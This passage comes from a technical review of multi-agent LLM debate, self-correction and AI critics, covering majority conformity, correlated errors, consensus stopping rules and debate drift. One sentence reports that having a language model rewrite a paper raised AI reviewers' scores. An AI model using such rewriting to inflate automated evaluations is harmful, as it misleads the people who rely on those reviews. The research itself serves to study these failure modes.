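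Llama's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The comparison with the first vote also favours debate, because the vote used three answers and the debate used twelve. Reflection also used twelve answers, and debate had a clear advantage over it only with Llama, because Llama became less accurate when it revised alone. Unanimous wrong answers became more common with all three models.

Most of the agreement came from the dissenter switching to the majority's answer. When a group started split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

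All three models have only about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and they debated in one format, in English. Larger models' answers might stay more independent. The reflection control makes the direction of the effect fairly convincing for models like these, but the exact values may not hold for other systems.

### Why similar models settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a mathematical account of how a majority can take over a debate. In their model, an agent that reads a question first infers a "latent concept", the idea behind the text, and then writes an answer that fits it. The probability that it gives answer *z* is proportional to

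Σ*θ* P(*z* | *θ*) P(question | *θ*) P(*θ*) × Π*ⱼ* P(message *j* | *θ*)

The sum runs over all possible concepts *θ*. The terms before the multiplication sign describe what the agent would answer alone, and the product after it describes how the other agents' messages influence that answer.

The price question from the beginning of the report shows the effect of multiplying the likelihoods. One concept is that equal percentages cancel out, which leads to answer A. The other is that the second percentage applies to a larger amount, which leads to B. Suppose an undecided agent treats a message for A as twice as likely under the first concept as under the second, and a message for B as twice as likely under the second as under the first. If it reads two messages for A and one for B, the odds in favour of the first concept are 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or 2 to 1. With six for A and three for B, they are 8 to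 1, and with twenty and ten they are 1,024 to 1. The majority is two thirds each time, but the agent's certainty grows with the size of the group. In Choi and colleagues' model, the same majority would move an undecided agent towards 67% certainty and no further.

Multiplying in this way is reasonable if every message is separate evidence, but twenty messages from copies of one model that have read each other may contain little more evidence than one. An agent that applies the formula to them will be far too confident.

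Estornell and Liu prove three results about this model. First, if all the agents are identical, the chance that a round changes the concept they rate most likely approaches zero as the group grows. Second, if enough messages share a concept, that concept determines the next answer, regardless of the minority's messages or the question itself. Third, the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. An agent has a misconception if it rates a particular false concept as more plausible than the true one for more than half of the questions that come from the true concept.

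The first two results describe very large groups, while most debates have three to five agents, so they suggest a tendency but don't predict how a small debate will end. The result on misconceptions applies to small groups too, and it explains why adding agents may not help. Models learn from much of the same text, so a new agent is likely to make the same mistake.

Using models from different companies does not solve this, because their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match 33% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models,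 even when they shared neither. Some of the overlap may come from questions with one very tempting wrong option, but a debate on such a question would still start with a wrong majority.

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the messages that agents read. Diversity pruning keeps the replies that differ most from each other. Estornell and Liu prove that this lowers the chance of the agents settling on a misconception that at least half of them hold. Quality pruning keeps the replies closest in meaning to the question. Misconception refutation tries to find and refute mistaken ideas in the replies. They report that these changes improved debate on four question sets with GPT, Llama and Mistral models. Quality pruning looks the weakest of the three in a case like the price question, because the claim that equal percentages cancel out is as close in meaning to the question as the correct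 reasoning is.

### AI reviewers of conference papers

The same problem appears in peer review, which people also do as a panel. Several reviewers rate a paper independently, read the authors' reply and discuss the paper, and then a more senior reviewer called an area chair recommends a decision. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran up to eight models through these stages on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi.

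Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as the human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors. All eight reviews combined missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised.

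It doesn't take a very high correlation to shrink a panel this much. For any number of voters *N*, the formula for effective independent voters becomes *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.3, eight voters are worth 2.6, and no number of voters is worth more than 3.3. (Wei and colleagues measured equivalence to human reviewers, who also share some errors, so their figure isn't directly comparable.)

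*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate experiment with nine models acting as area chairs, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Part of that gap is expected, because the conferences had the human reviews when they made their decisions.

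Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and prompts against conformity. None restored independent judgment while improving the panel's scores. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which compared human and AI reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, also found excessive agreement among AI reviewers, both on the same paper and across papers. It also reports that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the AI reviewers' scores. Adding more reviewers gives little protection if they share such a weakness.

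These studies treat human judgment as the standard, and it may not be a very good one. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had already judged the expert reviews unusually good. So when eight models all rate a paper differently from its human reviewers, they may share an error or may have noticed something the humans missed, and the correlation is the same in both cases. King and Worthington's result is also compatible with a redundant panel, since one AI review can be excellent while the next seven add little to it.

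### Stopping when everyone agrees

A common way to save computation is to end a debate as soon as all the agents agree. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the agreed answer is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 hard multiple-choice questions in eight fields, from mathematics to law, and then debated for three rounds.

The agents gave different first answers on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimous but wrong on 469 of them (23.9%). The share was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. On the 2,195 questions where they agreed from the start, they ended up unanimous but wrong on 117 (5.3%). Unanimity was therefore wrong far more often when it followed disagreement, yet a rule that stops at agreement treats both cases alike. Questions that cause disagreement are also harder, and Wang and colleagues had no reflection control,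 so it is unclear how many of the 469 errors came from peer influence. However, the cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

A system that stops at consensus also cannot decline to answer. If the agents still disagree in the last round, it acts on the answer with the most support.

### Sets of plausible answers

Wang and colleagues propose using conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. Each agent states a probability for every option, and a program averages these over the agents. The program then scores a set of calibration questions with known answers by subtracting the right answer's average probability from 1, so an average of 70% gives a score of 0.30. To include the right answer 95% of the time with 99 calibration questions, it uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold.

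If that threshold is 0.80, the program keeps every option with an average probability of at least 20%. If the agents end up giving A 70% and B 30% on the price question, the program keeps both, and the system passes the question and both options to a person. If they give A 95% and B 5%, only A remains, and the system acts on it even though A is wrong. If no option reaches 20%, the question goes to a person for a full review.

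The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, provided that new questions resemble the calibration questions. This holds even if the agents' stated probabilities are poor. But the guarantee applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops at the first round with one option left. It also doesn't guarantee 95% accuracy among sets that contain only one answer.

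After the last round, the sets contained more than one option for 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right answers. These figures imply that about 15% of all unanimous answers were wrong, but only about 4% of those the method would have accepted. A person would have to check the rest, which make up almost two fifths of the unanimous answers.

The results differ widely by field. In mathematics, the method flagged only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers. In law, it flagged 97.5% of the wrong ones but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Before the debate, it kept every option in law with an average probability of at least 2%. After three rounds, that threshold fell to 0.3%, presumably because agents that agreed on a wrong answer often gave the right one almost no probability. The average set contained 6.9 of the ten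 options.

A much simpler rule, flagging every question on which the average probability of the top answer was below 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers, with 26.8% false alarms. Conformal prediction adds its guarantee and a short list of candidate answers for the person who takes over.

An even simpler rule would flag every question on which the agents' first answers differed. By Wang and colleagues' counts, this would have caught 469 of the 586 wrong unanimous answers (80%), while also flagging between 39% and 44% of the right ones. It has more false alarms, but it needs no calibration questions or stated probabilities. The system would have to keep the first answers, because a record of the final consensus doesn't include them.

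### A sequential test

Wang and colleagues tested prediction sets on real models. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested another stopping rule both in simulation and on real models. It adapts the sequential probability ratio test, a classical method for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions agree, from 0 to 1. The program compares how likely that score would be in a debate that has usefully converged (*f*₁) and in one that has not (*f*₀), and adds up the evidence over the rounds:

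Λ = Σ*ᵣ* log[*f*₁(*sᵣ*) / *f*₀(*sᵣ*)]

Here *sᵣ* is the judge's score in round *r*. With target error rates of 5%, the debate stops once the evidence favours either possibility by 19 to 1. If each round's score is five times as likely in a useful debate as in one that isn't useful, the debate ends after two rounds, at 25 to 1. If the evidence never reaches 19 to 1 either way, the debate stops after eight rounds.

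In the simulation, the rule needed about 2.4 to 2.6 rounds on average, compared with a fixed five, and identified the type of debate correctly about 98% of the time. These results are weak evidence about real debates, because Morandi chose the simulated score distributions to produce the planned number of rounds. The error guarantee also assumes that each round's score is independent evidence, which is doubtful when the agents have read each other. In simulations with strongly correlated scores, error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%.

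In the real test, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated, and Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as the judge. Morandi fitted *f*₁ to debates that ended with the right answer and *f*₀ to debates that ended with a wrong one, using 40 separate questions per task. The table gives accuracy in percent, then the average number of model calls per question.

| | General knowledge | School mathematics |
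|---|---|---|
| Vote over three first answers | 94.4 / 3 | 99.0 / 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 93.8 / 15 | 99.0 / 15 |
| Sequential test | 94.2 / 32 | 97.0 / 4.1 |

On school mathematics, the rule nearly always stopped after one round and needed 3.7 times fewer calls than the fixed debate. But the plain vote used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate. With about 200 questions per task, all of the accuracy differences could be due to chance.

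On general-knowledge questions, the rule let debates run to the eight-round limit 99.5% of the time. The judge's average score was 0.95 for debates that ended with a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended with the right one, so the test could not use agreement to tell them apart. A simpler rule that stopped at high agreement would have looked more efficient here, but it would have accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones.

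Morandi argues that the calibration step is therefore useful in itself, because a designer can use it to find out, before the system is used, that agreement is uninformative. That is sensible, but 40 questions are too few when the models are this accurate. At the measured accuracies, the models would get two or three of the 40 wrong on general knowledge and usually one at most on school mathematics. A designer would need many more wrong answers to learn how the judge scores them.

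## Models correcting themselves alone compared with models correcting each other

In several of the experiments above, agents that revised alone did about as well as agents that debated. Researchers had proposed debate partly because they doubted that a model could correct itself.

The dispute began in 2023, when Madaan and colleagues reported that models could improve their own drafts, especially where quality is a matter of preference. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised chat replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time. Specific critiques helped most. When ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with critiques that named what to change, 31.2 with general advice and zero with no critique.

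To test their claim that a model reflecting alone stays with its first answer, Liang and colleagues forced models through five rounds and checked by hand how often each answer contradicted the one before. Models reflecting alone rarely contradicted themselves, even when they were wrong. Reflection raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the paper's trick questions by 1.5 points, while debate raised it by 11. The contradiction counts are weak evidence for debate, though, because the prompt told one debater to disagree.

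Huang and colleagues found that models had nearly the opposite fault and gave up correct answers too easily. After one round of self-correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy on common sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds.

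Both findings can be true if models can't tell which of their answers are wrong. About three quarters of GPT-3.5's first answers to the trick questions were wrong, so pressure to disagree usually gave it a chance to correct a mistake. GPT-4 was wrong on fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems, so nearly every change risked replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues also traced one of the gains in Self-Refine to a poor initial prompt. The task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given words, and the critique prompt explained this requirement better than the initial prompt did. With a clearer initial prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1%.

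### Ten copies of a model under three conditions

*The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, compares debate with self-correction. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone would change the results.

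One benchmark, GSM-Hard, consists of school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, has multiple-choice questions on college physics and mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by tokens per question in thousands.

| | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 / 0.2 | 58.8 / 18.2 | 63.2 / 13.4 | 61.0 / 5.4 |
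| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 / 0.8 | 20.7 / 23.8 | 31.3 / 21.3 | 48.3 / 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 / 0.3 | 39.3 / 17.8 | 40.3 / 15.4 | 41.0 / 5.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 / 0.3 | 60.7 / 17.4 | 65.0 / 14.1 | 66.7 / 6.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 / 0.8 | 62.0 / 28.6 | 65.3 / 21.7 | 65.3 / 12.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 / 0.3 | 45.0 / 18.7 | 43.7 / 15.5 | 47.7 / 7.0 |

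Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons and used less than half the tokens. The reduction in tokens is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because Llama's differences could be chance and Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard disappeared with more random sampling (60.0% for self-correction, 61.7% for debate). But Ministral's 28-point gap on GSM-Hard is far too large to be chance.

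Self-correction here still uses ten agents and a vote. Much of its gain over a single answer may also come from the prompts, because the first prompt limited the agents to four lines and the revision prompt had no such limit. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote over those answers could not have scored higher than that, yet the group reached 61.0% after revising.

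A single agent given room to work through the problem and told to check itself often did as well as the group. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent matched the ten self-correcting agents at 66.7% with a tenth of their tokens, and one Ministral agent beat them, at 70.0%. On GSM-Hard, one Llama agent scored 40.0%, close to the group's 41.0%, but the longer prompt failed with Ministral (18.7%), and one Qwen agent reached only 43.5%. Still, a single agent uses so few tokens that a designer should try one before building either kind of correction loop.

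Debate did better than self-correction in two of the smaller follow-up tests. Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87.0% after self-correction, though self-correction was slightly ahead on GSM-Hard. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard by debating and 50.0% by self-correcting. In the master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) argues that debates usually disappoint because the debaters are too similar and too cooperative, and reports gains from deliberately diverse groups. But the Llama and Ministral team did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard, and a team of Qwen and Llama did worse with it on both benchmarks.

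### What the unrelated reasoning shows about noise

For Ministral on GSM-Hard, extra text lowered accuracy whether or not it was related to the problem. Accuracy was 48.3% with self-correction, 31.3% with unrelated reasoning and 20.7% with debate, so unrelated text alone caused a drop about three fifths as large as the drop with debate.

Qwen's results on the same benchmark have a different explanation. Its average agent was slightly more accurate after debate (56.1%) than after self-correction (54.0%) or unrelated reasoning (55.1%). But voting added only 2.7 points after debate, compared with 7.0 after self-correction and 8.1 after unrelated reasoning. The peers' messages seem to have helped individual agents a little, but they also made the agents' errors more alike, so the group's vote was less accurate after debate than in the other two conditions.

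The unrelated reasoning consisted of coherent solutions to other problems, which may have shown the agents useful arithmetic or formatting. After reading them, Qwen scored more than twice as high on GSM-Hard as it did with a single answer, so beating a single answer is again weak evidence that debate helps.

Peer messages can also prevent an agent from finishing its reply. In an earlier version of the MMLU-Hard experiment, agents could write only 350 tokens per reply. By the last round of debate, 82.2% of Ministral's replies contained no readable answer, mostly because the agent reached the limit before stating one. Debate scored 26.3 points below self-correction, and raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut that gap to 3.3 points.

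### The oracle gap

A group can answer a question wrong even when one of its agents has the right answer. Suppose three agents answer ten questions. On six of them, at least two agents are right. On two, one agent is right but the others outvote it, and on the last two nobody is right. Majority voting scores 60%, while an oracle that picked a correct answer whenever there was one would score 80%. This 20-point difference is the oracle gap.

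Bertalanič and Fortuna found the largest oracle gap in Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard. At least one agent had the right answer after the last round on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. They attribute oracle gaps mainly to agents copying the majority, but that explanation fits this case badly because only 26.5% of Ministral's agents ended with the previous round's most common answer, the lowest share in the main experiment.

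A smaller gap isn't always better. If the two outvoted agents in the example switch to the majority's answer, the gap falls to zero while the score stays at 60%. Something similar happened on MMLU-Hard, where the gap was smaller after debate than after self-correction for all three models. With Llama it was 24.3 points after debate and 41.7 after self-correction, but that was because at least one agent was right on only 69.3% of the questions after debate, compared with 89.3% after self-correction.

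Multiple-choice tests also inflate the gap. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so a large gap may reflect varied guesses more than lost knowledge. GSM-Hard requires numerical answers, so lucky guesses are much less likely there.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A critic can make two kinds of mistakes, whether it is checking its own work or a peer's. It can miss a real error, or it can raise a false alarm about correct work. (The usual technical terms are confusing here. A "false negative" is an accepted faulty proof in Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, but a rejected correct program in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).)

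False alarms do the most harm when most answers are already right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a critic flags 60% of the wrong answers but also 20% of the right ones. That makes 6 wrong answers and 18 right ones. The model then rewrites all 24, fixing half of the wrong ones and spoiling a third of the right ones. It gains 3 right answers and loses 6, so the total falls from 90 to 87. If only 50 answers had been right, the same rates would have raised the total to about 62.

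This critic does harm whenever its false-alarm rate is above 10% if 90 answers are right, or above about 1% if 99 are right. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem in AI tools for schools, where real failures had become so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models miss wrong steps and how often they object to correct ones. Mathematicians labelled 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for olympiad-level problems, and 29 models then judged the steps. Weak critics accepted almost every step. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 79%. Gemini also objected to about 12% of the correct steps, compared with 2% or 3% for the other two.

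*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same solutions for a harder task, in which the critic had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The table includes Qwen3-8B reasoning at length, and FARE-20B, which is the general model gpt-oss-20B trained further as a critic.

| Critic | First error found (% of faulty solutions) | False alarms (% of correct solutions) |
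|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be more critical | 18.0 | 21.4 |
| The same, most common of eight verdicts | 18.8 | 7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| FARE-20B | 28.5 | 23.8 |
| FARE-20B with adjusted strictness | 37.3 | 19.0 |

Training a model to reason at length did not make it a reliable critic. When told to be more critical, Qwen found a few more errors, but its false alarms more than tripled. Taking a vote over eight verdicts removed most of the added false alarms but helped it find hardly any more errors. The trained critic found more errors than the model it came from but also raised more false alarms. The false-alarm rates are rough because, judging by the percentages, only about 42 solutions were fully correct.

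The last row comes from a method that changes the critic's internal state just before it writes about each step. Zhou and colleagues had noticed that critics often seemed to accept or reject a step first and then write a justification. In one example, Qwen3-8B accepted a step that simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44. After the adjustment, it did the arithmetic and got *x* + 59. A small program also estimates whether the whole solution is correct and makes the critic stricter or more lenient.

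Newer models still accept flawed proofs and reject correct ones. Naik and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models judge proofs that people had already graded. The open models accepted flawed proofs more often than the two frontier models, by 13.3 percentage points on average, but both groups rejected correct proofs at nearly the same rate. A strict prompt with step-by-step grading instructions made all the models reject more correct proofs. GPT-5.2 had the largest fall in balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct and flawed proofs), at 27.3 points.

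False alarms also vary widely between models. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 70B objected to 47% of correct database queries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 33%, o1-preview to 7% and o3-mini to none. There were only 15 queries, so even these differences were not statistically significant.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that all six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had more trouble detecting omissions than contradictions or invented facts. Sometimes a critic notices the problem and approves the text anyway. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning rejected only 48.4% of definitions with altered structure, compared with at least 87% for the other models. It often stated correctly what was missing but judged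 the definition acceptable. A critique loop that uses only the verdict would lose that observation.

### What makes critique useful

Self-correction works better when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this on logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. These puzzles can be hard to solve, but the model can check an answer just by going through the conditions. One revision without outside help raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

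On multiple-choice questions from a general reasoning benchmark, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. In a word game with no single right answer, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. These results update the pessimistic findings of 2023, but Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single answer, so a vote among several answers using the same compute might have gained as much.

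Stronger models may gain less from reviewing their own answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors, because stronger models' remaining errors are deeper. Stav and colleagues' results partly support this. Gemini 3 Pro fixed only about 9% of its wrong answers to open-ended reasoning questions, the lowest share of the five models, but it fixed all of its errors on the logic puzzles.

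If a task has no conditions to check, a designer can require the critic to provide evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts an objection only if it includes something a verifier can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample, a failing test or two incompatible readings of the question. For factual claims, a retrieved document can serve as evidence. This requirement should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't help with errors the critic never notices, and a test only covers what its author thought to test. In the paint problem described earlier, both teams' programs ran properly, but one still allowed fractions of a can.

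Asking the critic to name the faulty step has mixed results. Pandit and colleagues asked models either to identify the first wrong step directly or to judge every step. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy from 52.5% to 66.1% and GPT-5's from 70.6% to 76.7%, but it led several weaker models to accept more faulty solutions. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 on a combined score for accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones, while sampling several quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B and voting hardly helped.

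Several different prompts can find errors that one prompt misses. Naik and colleagues found that critics often repeated a proof's flawed argument, or silently filled a gap in it and then accepted the proof. One of their prompts makes use of this gap-filling by telling the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. A set of 12 prompts caught nearly all of 140 errors, while the strictest prompt alone caught 108. Prompts designed to find errors also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set and accepted a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, but required 12 calls per proof instead of one.

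The evidence for using a different model as the critic is mixed. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so it raised fewer false alarms about its own work. Gemini was also worst at catching its own errors, but GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, and Claude Sonnet 4 was too weak a critic to catch the errors of either stronger model. A second model therefore helps only if it can catch the first model's mistakes, and some mistakes are hard for both to catch.

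## Debates that drift from the question or never settle

A debate can also go wrong after the agents have found a good answer, because each further round gives them another chance to change it. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) call this "problem drift", a gradual loss of performance as the agents move away from the original task.

In one study, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B discussed examples from ten tasks for seven rounds each. Each copy had an expert role suited to the example, such as translator or lawyer. In each round, a copy could agree with the current solution or propose a better one, and the group then voted. In 99% of cases the copies first agreed within two rounds, so most of the discussion took place after that.

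### Measuring drift

Becker and colleagues measure how much each round changes the quality of the group's answer:

FOCUS*ᵣ* = *M*(*ŷᵣ*, *y*) − *M*(*ŷᵣ*₋₁, *y*)

Here *ŷᵣ* is the group's answer after round *r*, *y* is the reference answer, and *M* scores the match between them from 0 to 1. A debate drifts if the changes in score between rounds add up to less than zero over several rounds. This sum equals the last score minus the first. For example, if the scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, the changes are −0.10 and +0.05, which add up to −0.05. A debate recovers if the score later returns to its earlier level.

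Drift here means that the answer got worse, even if the agents stayed on the subject. Becker and colleagues also measured how closely the messages resembled the task description, but the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.024.

The table shows the results for seven of the tasks, as percentages of debates. The last column shows the share of drifting debates that recovered.

| | Worse after round 7 than round 1 | Better | Drifted at some point | Recovered |
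|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 69.5 | 26.5 | 88.6 | 19.8 |
| News summaries | 54.1 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 19.0 |
| Translation | 69.9 | 13.2 | 76.3 | 8.5 |
| Following instructions | 11.8 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 44.7 |
| Filling in a blank | 8.6 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 39.4 |
| Algebra problems | 4.7 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 39.1 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 5.8 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 18.5 |

On all ten tasks, more debates got worse than improved. On the three knowledge tests, between 8.2% and 8.7% of debates got worse. On one of these, a hard multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by 4.65 points between the first and last rounds. The largest drop came at the start of the debate, so the loss was less gradual than "drift" suggests.

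The rates on open-ended tasks are high partly because the scoring compares each text with a single reference, so any rewording changes the score. If a group rewords its answer twice, and each rewording is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, 75% of debates will show at least one drop in score. In one translation debate, the agents replaced "statement" with "assertion" and "arrogant" with "presumptuous". The score for word overlap with the reference fell from 56.6 to zero, although the meaning had hardly changed. Translations got worse much more often than they got better (69.9% against 13.2%), which is stronger evidence of harm. On the multiple-choice tasks, a drop in score always means that a right answer became wrong.

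### What people found in the transcripts

Eight people read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt covered the round in which the score fell and the round before it, and readers could mark several faults per excerpt. The most common fault was a lack of progress, such as repetition or circular discussion (60 excerpts), followed by poor feedback (45), a lack of clarity, including overanalysis and trivial changes (43), and failure to follow the task (35). Knowledge gaps and logical errors each appeared in 28.

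Repetition alone can't lower a score, because the score only drops if the answer changes. Becker and colleagues think that agents with nothing new to add start to suggest small changes, some of which make the answer worse. In one debate, the agents had to repeat, word for word, a question about the actor who played Gandalf and then answer it. They did this correctly in the first round. In the second, an agent in the role of a pop culture enthusiast suggested explaining that the actor had played two versions of the character. The others accepted a new response that broke the instruction by starting with a heading instead of the question.

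The readers saw only debates that drifted, so the counts don't show whether these faults are rarer in debates that keep a good answer. In 29 excerpts they found none of the listed faults.

### Detecting drift and repairing it

The detector, DRIFTJudge, is another copy of the agents' model. After each round it reads the task and the group's last two solutions and judges which is better. If it judges the newer one worse, the system can either delete the round and rerun it once or call DRIFTPolicy, a fourth agent that reads the exchange and posts advice. DRIFTPolicy's prompt lists the faults that Becker and colleagues had identified, such as going off topic or making insignificant changes.

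On the hard multiple-choice test, DRIFTJudge caught 57% of the drifting rounds and wrongly flagged 8% of the rounds that had not drifted. Only 15% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 24 in every 1,000 rounds drifted, and that the judge would catch 14 of them and raise 78 false alarms. Its accuracy was 91%, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 98% of the time.

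To test the repairs separately from this weak detector, Becker and colleagues used the answer key to decide when to apply them. Of 373 debates, 49 drifted without repair, about 40 with DRIFTPolicy and about 36 when the system reran the round. DRIFTPolicy reduced the number of drifting debates by about 19%, and rerunning reduced it by 27%. The paper also reports 31% for DRIFTPolicy, a figure its conclusion attributes to weaker agents.

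When DRIFTJudge replaced the answer key, DRIFTPolicy reduced the accuracy lost over seven rounds from 3.66 points to 0.08 for Qwen2-7B, a smaller model. For Llama, rerunning worked better and reduced the loss from 4.65 points to 2.59. The detector and DRIFTPolicy added 8.5% to the computation the debate required. These losses are measured from the first round, so even the best repair only returned the group to roughly its starting accuracy. Stopping after one round would have been as accurate and required far less computation. It would have missed the gains some debates made later, but on these tasks the later losses outweighed them.

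### Debates that lose their majority

In Becker and colleagues' debates, each round ended with a vote and a random choice broke any tie, so the group always had an answer. Without such a rule, agents can lose an agreement they already had. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answer 500 four-option questions from a medical exam, read each other's replies and answer again. The share of questions on which no two agents gave the same answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2%. On a second medical set, averaging seven or eight options per question, it rose from 5.6% to 14.2%.

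They then tested a stricter format for the replies. Each agent must make a specific, falsifiable claim and support it with a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate round, it must also say whether it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent, and it must support any disagreement in the same way. An agent may change its answer only if a peer offers more convincing support or if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning. With these rules, 0.4% of exam questions had no majority answer after the debate.

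The rules preserved agreement but did not make the answers more accurate. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than in ordinary debate with Qwen on both sets, and 6 points lower with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions, though all of these differences could be chance. Ordinary debate barely changed accuracy. If questions without a majority count as wrong, then either most of the majorities lost during it must have been wrong already, or the debate corrected about as many other answers.

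The "illusion" in the title concerns agents that agree on an answer. In one of Wang and Yang's examples, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works. After ordinary debate, agents with the same answer contradicted each other less often, but their reasoning also became slightly less similar. The drop in contradictions is doubtful because the comparison leaves out questions on which the agents no longer had a majority answer. Counting those questions as full contradictions turns the drop into a rise.

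### Why the same procedure can create agreement or destroy it

In Batra and colleagues' experiments, almost every group ended unanimous, while Wang and Yang's groups often ended in disagreement. Whether a group agrees depends on how strongly agents move towards their peers' answers and how often they change their answers for other reasons.

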